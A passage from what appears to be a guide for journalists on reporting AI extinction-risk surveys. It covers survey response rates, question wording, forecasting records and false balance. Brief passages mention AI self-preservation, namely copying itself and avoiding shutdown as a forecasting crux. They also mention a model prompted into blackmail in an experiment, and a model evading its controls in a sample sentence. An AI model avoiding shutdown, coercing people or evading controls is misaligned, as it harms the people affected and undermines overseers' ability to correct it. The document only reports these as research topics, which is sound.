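The worry with the large surveys is about the people who didn't reply. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, addressed this in an FAQ, where she pointed out that her survey had a response rate of 15% and the UCL survey had 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give its rate as 7.6%. Both UCL figures are right, but they count different groups. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 began the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). Grace's 15% counts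 everyone who entered any response at all, so the fairest comparison is with the 7.6%, which is still only about half her rate.

Even a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If the half of the survey's participants who put the risk at 5% or more are about 1,390 people, they make up only 7% of those invited. In principle, everyone who didn't respond could think the risk is zero.

Grace has several reasons to doubt that researchers worried about AI were more likely to take or finish the survey. About 95% of those who answered one question went on to the end, so few people quit when they reached the word "extinction". The best evidence comes from a question about how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate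 was 5%, the same as for all respondents, and these people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists produced the 5%, but it also means that much of the headline figure comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. It also doesn't account for those who declined because they objected to the questions. When AI Impacts asked non-participants for their reasons in 2024, only 12 replied, which is far too few to draw conclusions from. Two of them said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research.

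Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the 2023 survey and declined to take part after reading the questions, Scientific American reported. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply, but only because she generally ignores requests for extra work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and notes that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

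The UCL sample is also skewed. More than three quarters of its members worked at universities or research organisations, while companies build most of the leading AI systems. The survey was only in English and offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly but, unlike AI Impacts, they don't report trying to measure the difference.

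### Objections to the questions themselves

Dietterich mainly complained that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect disaster. For some, participants had to assume that machines will come to outperform humans at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. This criticism is fair for the question with five possible effects, and a report of its 5% should include the assumption. It doesn't apply to the three versions of the extinction question, which didn't require that assumption and had similar medians.

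Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. The version about losing control names a cause, but only vaguely. His objection has merit, because two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of different events. Grace accepts much of this. She lists as a weakness of the survey that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and says that AI researchers seem more often to be concerned about other things.

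O'Donovan and colleagues go further and reject the whole approach. They think that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. An open-ended question lets researchers say what matters to them in their own words, but their answers don't show how likely they think any outcome is. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" might put the chance of extinction at zero or at 30%.

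AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers told Scientific American that the movement's concerns may have influenced the survey questions. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to participants to reduce bias. The UCL team also has a point of view, since it presents its 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term dangers. A reporter can mention both facts briefly, but they don't settle whether either result is right, and the wording and sampling are more useful for judging that.

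People who write a small percentage may not mean it literally. In one experiment, changing the question format dramatically changed the public's answers, and someone who thinks extinction is barely possible might write 5% because it feels small. Grace finds this hard to believe of her participants. She says that if they wanted a tiny number and felt bound to use whole ones, they would have chosen 0% or 1%. If reflection made people realize they had meant one in a million, those who had thought a lot about the subject should also have given lower figures, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. Still, the doubt remains because nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI researchers.

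### How well have they predicted AI so far?

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, but many forecasts about AI progress have come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of them with what happened over the preceding 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

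Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters on the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI agents would complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. Agents did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they reached $100 billion by July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

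Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and his article partly vindicates him. But he scores his own forecasts too, and most of those he got wrong also predicted slower progress than occurred. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Not everything went faster than people expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

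Mistaken forecasts about AI and mathematics are weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe than they might seem, because predicting when AI will prove theorems is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people. A person could be wrong by 28 years about mathematics and still be right that the danger is negligible.

Errors in forecasting AI progress still bear indirectly on forecasts of catastrophe. The panel's own experts think a catastrophe by 2050 is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. If they have been underestimating the speed of progress, they have probably given too little weight to rapid progress, and their overall estimate of 2% should move some way towards 5%. This argument relies only on the experts' own beliefs, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who has watched AI improve rapidly for 18 months without a mass disaster might also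 decide that rapid progress is less dangerous than it looked. Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress does at least make it hard to argue that their low estimates of catastrophe come from a proven better understanding of AI than the experts have.

### What would close the gap?

Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read, argue and make forecasts together for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

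The 20% and 0.12% figures are quotable but poor survey evidence, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists suggested people for the concerned group, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. A report that "experts say 20% and superforecasters say 0.12%" would present two groups picked for their extreme views as representative of experts and superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, which didn't select people for their opinions, the experts' figure was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, although that question covered only extinction.

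The project was designed to find out why people disagree, and it ruled out two explanations. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other. They also largely agreed on whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

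The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced system. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Asked when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

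Over a thousand years, the gap between the two groups nearly disappears. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Many sceptics found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. So a "sceptic" here is roughly someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and it would be wrong to report that sceptics think AI is safe.

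The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics cared about this question because they distrusted theory and wanted a demonstration. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

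That sounds like stubbornness, but part of it is arithmetic. Call the catastrophe C and some future finding F. The probability that both happen can't exceed the probability of C alone, so

P(C given F) × P(F) ≤ P(C)

and therefore P(C given F) can be at most P(C) / P(F). Take a sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.12% and gives the finding a one in ten chance. However shocking the finding, it can't consistently raise her estimate above 1.2%. To bring her up to 20%, it would have to be something to which she had given a chance of no more than 0.6%. In other words, only a great surprise can turn a consistent sceptic into a worried person. The rule is much less strict for a worried person who might become calmer, but the concerned group expected much of the danger to come after 2030, so a quiet few years would reassure them only a little.

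A single incident is therefore unlikely to settle the debate, and "What would change your mind?" is a better interview question than "What's your p(doom)?" The concerned participants mostly answered it by naming results from research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, while the sceptics named lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

### Are the numbers any use for policy?

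The survey results seem to strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy because they rest on neither past cases nor a tested theory. Respondents gave a narrower event a higher median probability than a broader one, superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of 100 billion, and thoughtful people argued for two months and barely changed their estimates. Experts misjudged the timing of a mathematical breakthrough by 28 years, even though they were forecasting something with a long history. Dietterich doubts that most participants in such surveys do any careful risk analysis.

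Grace herself writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but she defends asking for them on two other grounds. One is that the survey shows some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to say that none were, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Whether the right median is 2% or 10% hardly matters for refuting that claim.

Her other reason is that guessing is unavoidable. Whether a government regulates AI or leaves it alone, it is betting on how large the harms will be, even if nobody writes down a number. She thinks the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

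A minister who says the risk is too speculative to act on does seem, in effect, to be treating it as low. But it doesn't follow that the survey median is the guess to use. A bad number can be worse than admitting we don't know if it makes people stop investigating or mistake a guess for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that governments don't need to rely on any one figure, since they can prefer measures that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

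How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. Suppose that a requirement to report serious AI accidents is justified if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.01%. Nearly every median in this section is higher than that, so the government doesn't need to know who is right. Suppose instead that a ban on new models is justified only above 5%. The decision then depends on whether the government believes the panel's experts or the summit's leaders, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong in this second case. A policy paper that quotes a probability should say how high the probability would need to be to justify its recommendation.

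The low figures also call for caution because they may already allow for government intervention. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If the 2% for 2050 takes such intervention into account, citing it as a reason for governments not to intervene would be circular.

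A government most needs to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and most of these surveys didn't include that question. The forecasts for slow and rapid progress come closest, but they compare two imagined worlds that may differ in many ways besides speed, so the gap between 2% and 10% by 2100 isn't the effect of a law that slows AI down. AIRO has begun to produce forecasts that assume particular policies, though the Forecasting Research Institute calls them preliminary. Dietterich, who refused to fill in Grace's survey, wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace similarly says that rough estimates like hers are often a reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than for acting on the exact numbers.

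## Deciding how much room to give each side

Once a writer knows how far apart the estimates are, they decide whom to quote and at what length. Reporters usually quote one person from each side. This works well for many stories, but in coverage of climate change and vaccines it gave readers a false idea of what scientists thought. Coverage of AI risk could make the same mistake. The solution journalists found for climate change only partly fits AI risk, because it depends on knowing where most experts stand.

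### What balance protects

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) uses the media scholar Robert Entman's definition of balance, which requires reporters to present the legitimate spokespeople on each side of a significant dispute and give them roughly equal attention.

In politics, balance protects readers from the reporter's opinions. No expert can settle whether taxes should rise, and a journalist who has to give the other side a fair hearing will find it harder to pass off her preference as news. Balance also protects the reporter, who often has neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim. If she quotes two scientists who contradict each other, she avoids backing the wrong one. Dunwoody and Peters, whom Boykoff and Boykoff cite, describe balance as a substitute for checking whether claims are valid.

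Equal time can favour whoever has the simpler message because, as Boykoff and Boykoff note, new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones. On AI, "we can always switch it off" takes a few seconds to say, and so does "it will kill us all". Someone who thinks the risk is about 3%, mostly after 2040 and mostly if progress is fast, needs several minutes to explain that view but will probably get the same few seconds.

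### How it failed on climate and vaccines

Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading US newspapers for news stories on global warming from 1988 to 2002 and found 3,543. They read about every sixth one, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming:

| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
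| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

By then the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, had repeatedly concluded that humans were contributing to climate change. Just over half of the stories therefore treated the human contribution as an open question, though most climate scientists no longer disputed it.

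At first, in 1988 and 1989, most of the newspapers' stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change, as scientists did. This changed in 1990, when the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Some people set out to exploit the norm of balance. A draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, leaked to the press in 1998, proposed budgeting $600,000 for media and measuring success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

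Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78.20% of 367 newspaper stories gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action on warming, from voluntary to mandatory. They call this bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts the finding about causes but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because climate scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether to make cuts compulsory also depends on costs and values, and other people have a legitimate say in those. Similarly, a survey of AI researchers is a reason to give some estimates of the danger more room than others, but a much weaker reason to give the researchers' preferred laws more room.

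The vaccine story began with a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, in which the physician Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Christopher Clarke of Cornell University later studied how newspapers covered the supposed link from 1998 to 2006. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013), quoting CJR's *Sticking with the truth* (2013), reports that 60% of British articles and 49% of American ones were "balanced". These figures somewhat overstate how common false balance was, because Clarke's definition included articles that mentioned neither view. But the one-sided British articles leaned towards claims that the link was real.

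### What two opposing quotes do to readers

Counting articles doesn't show how they affect readers. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (Dixon and Clarke, 2013), 327 people read one of four articles: one with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims against, one with only the claims for, or one about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided appeared to explain their lower certainty. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, found that a balanced article also made them less willing to vaccinate their future children.

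The obvious fix is to quote both people and add how many experts agree with each. Dunwoody calls this weight-of-evidence reporting. The journalist finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and reports it alongside the competing views. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether the quotes would still mislead people who saw the exact numbers.

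In Koehler's first experiments, participants saw how many critics had given a film a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated its overall score. Some also saw excerpts from the best and the worst review, labeled as such. They were slightly worse than those who saw only the counts at telling well-liked films from mediocre ones. In the first run, their average estimate for the well-liked films was 88.4 out of 100, against 90.0 for the counts-only group. The effect was larger when he made participants rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it.

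He then used responses from a real panel of economists. One statement was that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars; 93% of the economists agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Every participant who got this statement saw those percentages, and some also saw one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who didn't. Those who saw the comments thought there was less agreement among the economists, and were less inclined to say there was enough to guide government policy. It made no difference whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

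Koehler's experiments show that the numbers didn't repair all of the damage, but he had no group that read the quotes without the numbers, so we can't tell how much they repaired. Other research suggests that they help. Koehler cites three studies in which weight-of-evidence statements reduced the distortion. In one, numbers worked better with a photograph of a scientist or group of scientists representing the majority. In another, some of the distortion remained when the expert was merely described in words as part of a small minority. In climate experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, a statement emphasising the broad consensus led participants to give less weight to people who denied climate change.

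### The BBC and due weight

In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for its governing body, the BBC Trust. He thought the coverage was generally of high quality, but according to Chemistry World he found that an "over-rigid" application of the impartiality rules sometimes gave marginal opinions undue attention. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage* reported that he called the climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance". He proposed "due weight" instead, meaning that the room a view gets should depend on its scientific support.

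The BBC introduced workshops for its reporters, but in 2014 Jones complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford, 2014, *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'*). The BBC issued formal guidance on climate reporting only in September 2018, when its director of news sent staff a four-page crib sheet, which Hickman obtained (Hickman, 2018, *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*). In it, the BBC accepted the IPCC's position as the best science and told journalists that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate".

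### AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's position

Koehler puts agreement among climate scientists that humans are warming the planet at about 97%. Boykoff and Boykoff define bias as the distance between the coverage and the scientific consensus, so their method requires a consensus, and there isn't one for AI. In the surveys and forecasts described earlier, group medians ranged from 0.38% to 25%, partly because the groups were judging different events. The *International AI Safety Report* is perhaps the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment, but on loss of control it describes a disagreement among experts without resolving it.

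It isn't clear whose opinions a reporter should count. Machine-learning researchers know how to train a model, but epidemiologists are the people to ask whether an engineered virus could kill a tenth of humanity, and people who study governments are the ones to ask whether governments would intervene in time. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions but often have no special knowledge of AI. The weight of opinion differs depending on which group is counted, so a writer can get almost any answer by picking a group and calling its members "the experts".

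Koehler also tested two statements that divided the economists, including one that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed, 36% disagreed). For these statements, the opposing comments hardly changed how much agreement people perceived. So a pair of opposing quotes may do less harm when experts are already divided.

But the economists were answering a yes-or-no question, and one quote from each side is fair when 38% chose one answer and 36% the other. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are spread along a scale. A reader who hears from someone who puts it at 0% and someone who puts it at 95% may learn that specialists disagree without learning that many of them put it between 1% and 10%.

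Quoting only people from the middle can make experts seem to agree more than they do. In Koehler's film study, participants who saw excerpts from two typical reviews, instead of the best and worst, perceived more agreement among the critics than participants who saw only the counts. He suggests testing an approach that quotes several experts in proportion to how common each view is. That would suit coverage of AI better, but few articles have room for ten quotes. A writer with room for two or three should also state the range of expert views.

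It also helps to divide the story into separate questions. A reporter can check how a model behaved during a test, and if the records are clear, that part needs no opposing voice. The likelihood of a catastrophe calls for a range of estimates. What governments should do about the risk is a political question, and the norm of hearing from each side still makes sense there.

### Complaints from both directions

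Critics of climate change coverage complained that sceptics got too much room, and many critics of AI coverage now say the same of the people who give the warnings. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, attacks a 2026 documentary in which the director Daniel Roher asks prominent people whether AI will destroy the world. Weiss-Blatt objects that he treats the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky as equals, opens with the darkest predictions and challenges almost nobody. Viewers don't learn that Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, or that another interviewee, Connor Leahy, wants a 20-year pause.

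Some of these complaints are about accuracy, and they are strong whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. For example, an interviewee says an AI model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". According to Weiss-Blatt, the researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result. The experiment may still be worth reporting, but viewers can't judge it without knowing how it was set up.

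Her charge of false balance is harder to sustain, because it assumes that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, and researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median answer was 5%, showed no such agreement. The charge does hold against a film that opens with people who think extinction almost inevitable, because that gives prominence to a view most researchers in the survey didn't share. The mean answer was 16.2%, so at most about one in six respondents can have said 95% or higher, since a larger share would have raised the mean even if everyone else had said zero.

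Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the problem begins before journalists decide how much room to give each side. He was dismayed that journalists covering the September 2026 warnings showed so little interest in where the claims came from and seemed to assume that the people who build AI must know best. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that arguing about the probabilities means accepting them. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how news coverage determines who counts as an expert.

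Building something doesn't make a person an authority on its effects on society. But a journalist who follows Ball completely and refuses to discuss probabilities has also taken a side, because readers will probably take the silence to mean that the danger isn't serious.

People who worry about AI have the opposite complaint, that saying "experts disagree" hides how many specialists see a real chance of disaster. A programme can deserve both complaints if it has one guest from each extreme, because that gives far too much room to people who are nearly certain and none to the many researchers who put the chance at a few per cent.

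### Why a minority view can matter

In most disputes, a large majority of experts is a good reason to give the minority little space. When the subject is a small chance of catastrophe, the right amount of space depends on what the minority is saying. Suppose four of the five engineers who inspect a bridge think it is safe, and the fifth thinks there is a 10% chance that it will collapse under the next bus. Few people would let the bus cross, even though most of the engineers think the bridge is safe.

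If we can't tell which of the engineers is right, one simple method is to give each the same weight and take the average. Even if the other four put the chance at exactly zero, the result is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2%

The same calculation applies if one informed person in five gives AI a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. To get the combined figure down to 0.01%, we would have to give the worried fifth a weight of 0.1%, which means being 99.9% sure that they are wrong. A majority of four to one is far too small to justify that confidence, although a good refutation of the minority's reasons might.

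Wakefield also warned of a danger that most experts didn't see, and newspapers that gave him room did harm. But researchers could test his claim by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and based on their findings, journalists could reasonably give it almost no weight. No comparable test exists for the claim that a future AI system will escape human control. That claim may still be false, but reporters can't yet leave it out for the same reason.

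The serious objection to this approach is that it rewards whoever names the highest figure. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers put the chance at 0.1% and 20 put it at 10%. The average is 2.08%. If one of the 20 changes her estimate to 99%, the average rises to 2.97%. If a sceptic lowers hers from 0.1% to zero, the average falls by only 0.001 percentage points. Someone who wants to influence the average can therefore raise it by exaggerating but can hardly lower it.

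Reporting a statistic that is harder to manipulate partly addresses this problem. "One in five put the chance at 10% or more" stays true whether the most worried person says 10% or 99%. The median doesn't change either, but a median of 0.1% would hide the worried fifth, so readers need both figures. A geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, is vulnerable to very low answers instead, because a single zero makes the result zero.

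A high estimate alone doesn't justify giving someone space in an article. A reporter can ask how the person arrived at it, whether others reached similar figures independently, and what would make the person lower it. Someone who answers these questions well deserves to have their reasons in the article, while someone who has only a frightening number may deserve just a brief mention. These are judgement calls, so two careful reporters could still give the same minority quite different amounts of space.

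### What happened when people read counterarguments

A fair-minded writer might put an objection after every argument for AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, which suggest that adding the objection has a surprisingly strong effect. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

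In the first poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 80 times. In the main poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. That difference is small, and chance alone would produce one as large about one time in 15.

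AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", and there are good reasons to be careful with it. It compares separate polls rather than people randomly assigned to see counterarguments or not. The answers were also noisy. Participants rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, the third most compelling of the eleven. The numbers also varied a lot depending on whether people answered by slider, text box or buttons.

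Still, a claim followed by a rebuttal may not leave readers where they started. They may side with the rebuttal simply because it is there. One reader of the post proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel this effect or tip readers back toward the claim. The effect doesn't depend only on who speaks last. In Koehler's experiment with economists, participants were more willing to say that there was enough agreement to guide policy when the first comment came from someone who agreed with the statement.

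The argument that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on extinction did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public. But participants in the polls had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%, and one reader suggested that those who began above 5% may have moved down towards the experts' figure. If so, the argument informed people quite well without frightening them, which is what a journalist should want.

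### What news coverage of AI has looked like

Ball and Weiss-Blatt describe a press full of stories about extinction, but researchers who counted articles mostly found otherwise, at least until 2024. Nielsen summarises several of these studies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 British study, nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies found that most coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic story.

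Most of this research predates the boom in chatbots. For more recent coverage, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used an AI model to find and sort the harms mentioned in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 12,385 articles that mentioned at least one harm. In the United States, 37.3% of these articles mentioned social, economic or environmental harms and 31.1% mentioned malicious use. Only 20.0% mentioned failures of AI safety, a category that ranges from chatbots with weak safeguards to human extinction. When writing about such failures, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls, so it may not represent coverage in subscription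 outlets.

According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães and Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that simple hype was less common than they had expected. Instead, the newspapers tended to present AI as unavoidable but its outcome as uncertain, often comparing it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the technology companies, because people who wanted to resist the technology altogether got too little space.

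Critics see mostly doom in AI coverage where researchers count product launches, perhaps partly because some articles are read far more than others. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* article on worst cases had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. An editor can therefore publish one of each and still have an audience that mostly reads about the worst. The studies stop before the autumn of 2026, when extinction became mainstream news, and none compares the room given to extinction claims with the spread of expert opinion, so they can't show whether the press gives these claims too much room or too little.

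### Money and membership

When someone warns of runaway AI, Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who they are, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for their work. Many of the best-known people who give such warnings belong to effective altruism or to the rationalist movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and online forums such as LessWrong. A few very rich donors have paid for much of the work on existential risk. In the film she criticises, Tristan Harris appears as a moderate between two camps. Viewers would probably have liked to know that his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction.

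Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about future extinction to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control what they have built. His evidence is mostly about timing. Some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of them then paused. He thinks they saw how useful the story was, but not that they plotted this together.

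Perhaps they did, but the theory doesn't explain why thousands of researchers, most of whom don't run AI companies, also put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. A company that calls its product potentially lethal also risks regulation and lawsuits, so it could have a commercial reason either to stress the danger or to play it down.

Knowing a source's interests can help readers understand why the source might distort the truth, or why a reporter hears from them so often, but not whether the claim is right. Membership of a movement is especially ambiguous, since a person may fear AI because her friends do, or may have found those friends because she already feared it. Attending one effective altruist meeting is also very different from being paid by a campaign.

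Reporters should disclose the relevant interests of everyone in the article, including critics of the warnings. Weiss-Blatt directs her questions mainly at people who warn of the danger, but a chief executive may be selling the technology whether he or she calls the danger remote or grave. Weiss-Blatt herself writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, which readers of her film review could fairly want to know (Techdirt told them). A short description beside the name is usually enough: "Harris, whose organisation has received money from a group that campaigns on AI risk" or "Amodei, whose company sells AI models".

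### Choosing sources and describing the spread

These rules follow from the evidence above, though nobody has tested them as a set on stories about AI:

1. Look up the spread of opinion before choosing whom to interview. Otherwise the most available people will determine what the spread seems to be.
2. Decide what each person is there to answer: what happened, how likely a disaster is, or what to do about it. Someone can be an expert on one of these and an ordinary citizen on the others.
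3. Include at least one person from the middle of the range. If there is room for only two people, state the range in the same paragraph. Koehler's participants had the numbers and the quotes on one screen, but readers of a long article may never reach a figure near the end.
4. Ask everyone who talks about the size of the risk for a figure and the reason behind it. If they refuse to give one, report the refusal and the reason for it.
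5. Give a minority view enough room to explain itself if it concerns a very large loss and nobody has refuted it. It doesn't need half the article.
6. Check who gets to answer whom. If every warning has a rebuttal and no rebuttal has a reply, the article will probably push readers one way.
7. Disclose an interest if it might change how a reader takes the quote, and use the same test for people on every side.

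The sentence that describes the spread should depend on its shape. In the examples below, only the figures from the 2022 tournament are real:

| Pattern of opinion | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Near-agreement | "Of the 100 security specialists who examined the test, 94 agreed that the model had evaded its controls, and three disagreed." |
| Mostly low estimates, with a long tail | "The typical researcher put the chance at 2%. Half gave figures between 0.5% and 8%, and a few went above 50%." |
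| A worried minority | "Four in five put the chance below 1%, but one in five put it at 10% or more." |
| Groups that differ | "In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%." |
| Many refusals | "Thirty of the 50 researchers gave an estimate, typically about 3%. The other 20 said that any number would be a guess." |
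| Agreement on the risk but not on policy | "Both put the chance at about 5%. She wants a pause, while he fears that a pause would let less careful developers take the lead." |

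## Choosing words, numbers and statements of uncertainty

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2% chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. A writer reporting this could call the catastrophe "very unlikely", put the odds at 1 in 50, compare the risk with that of dying in a car crash, or add that the experts might be wrong. All of these are defensible, but they give readers different impressions of the danger.

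Hardly any of the research on communicating uncertainty concerns AI. Psychologists have mostly tested how people respond to climate projections, weather forecasts, official statistics and information about illnesses, so applying their results to an unprecedented, one-off disaster takes some guesswork.

### Why "unlikely" doesn't mean 2%

A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "unlikely", that stands in for a number. Several organisations have tied such terms to fixed ranges, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of their scales. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for 0–10%, which includes a 2% chance. The European Food Safety Authority would call the same chance "extremely unlikely", and NATO would call it "highly unlikely". The IPCC's term also covers both of the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts,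 so using it for both would hide an eightfold disagreement.

Ordinary readers don't know these scales and guess badly at what the terms mean. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a study in which Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries eight sentences from an IPCC report. Each sentence contained a term such as "likely" or "very unlikely", and participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC meant. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people took unlikely events to be more probable than the scientists meant. A table converting the terms into numbers helped only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019).

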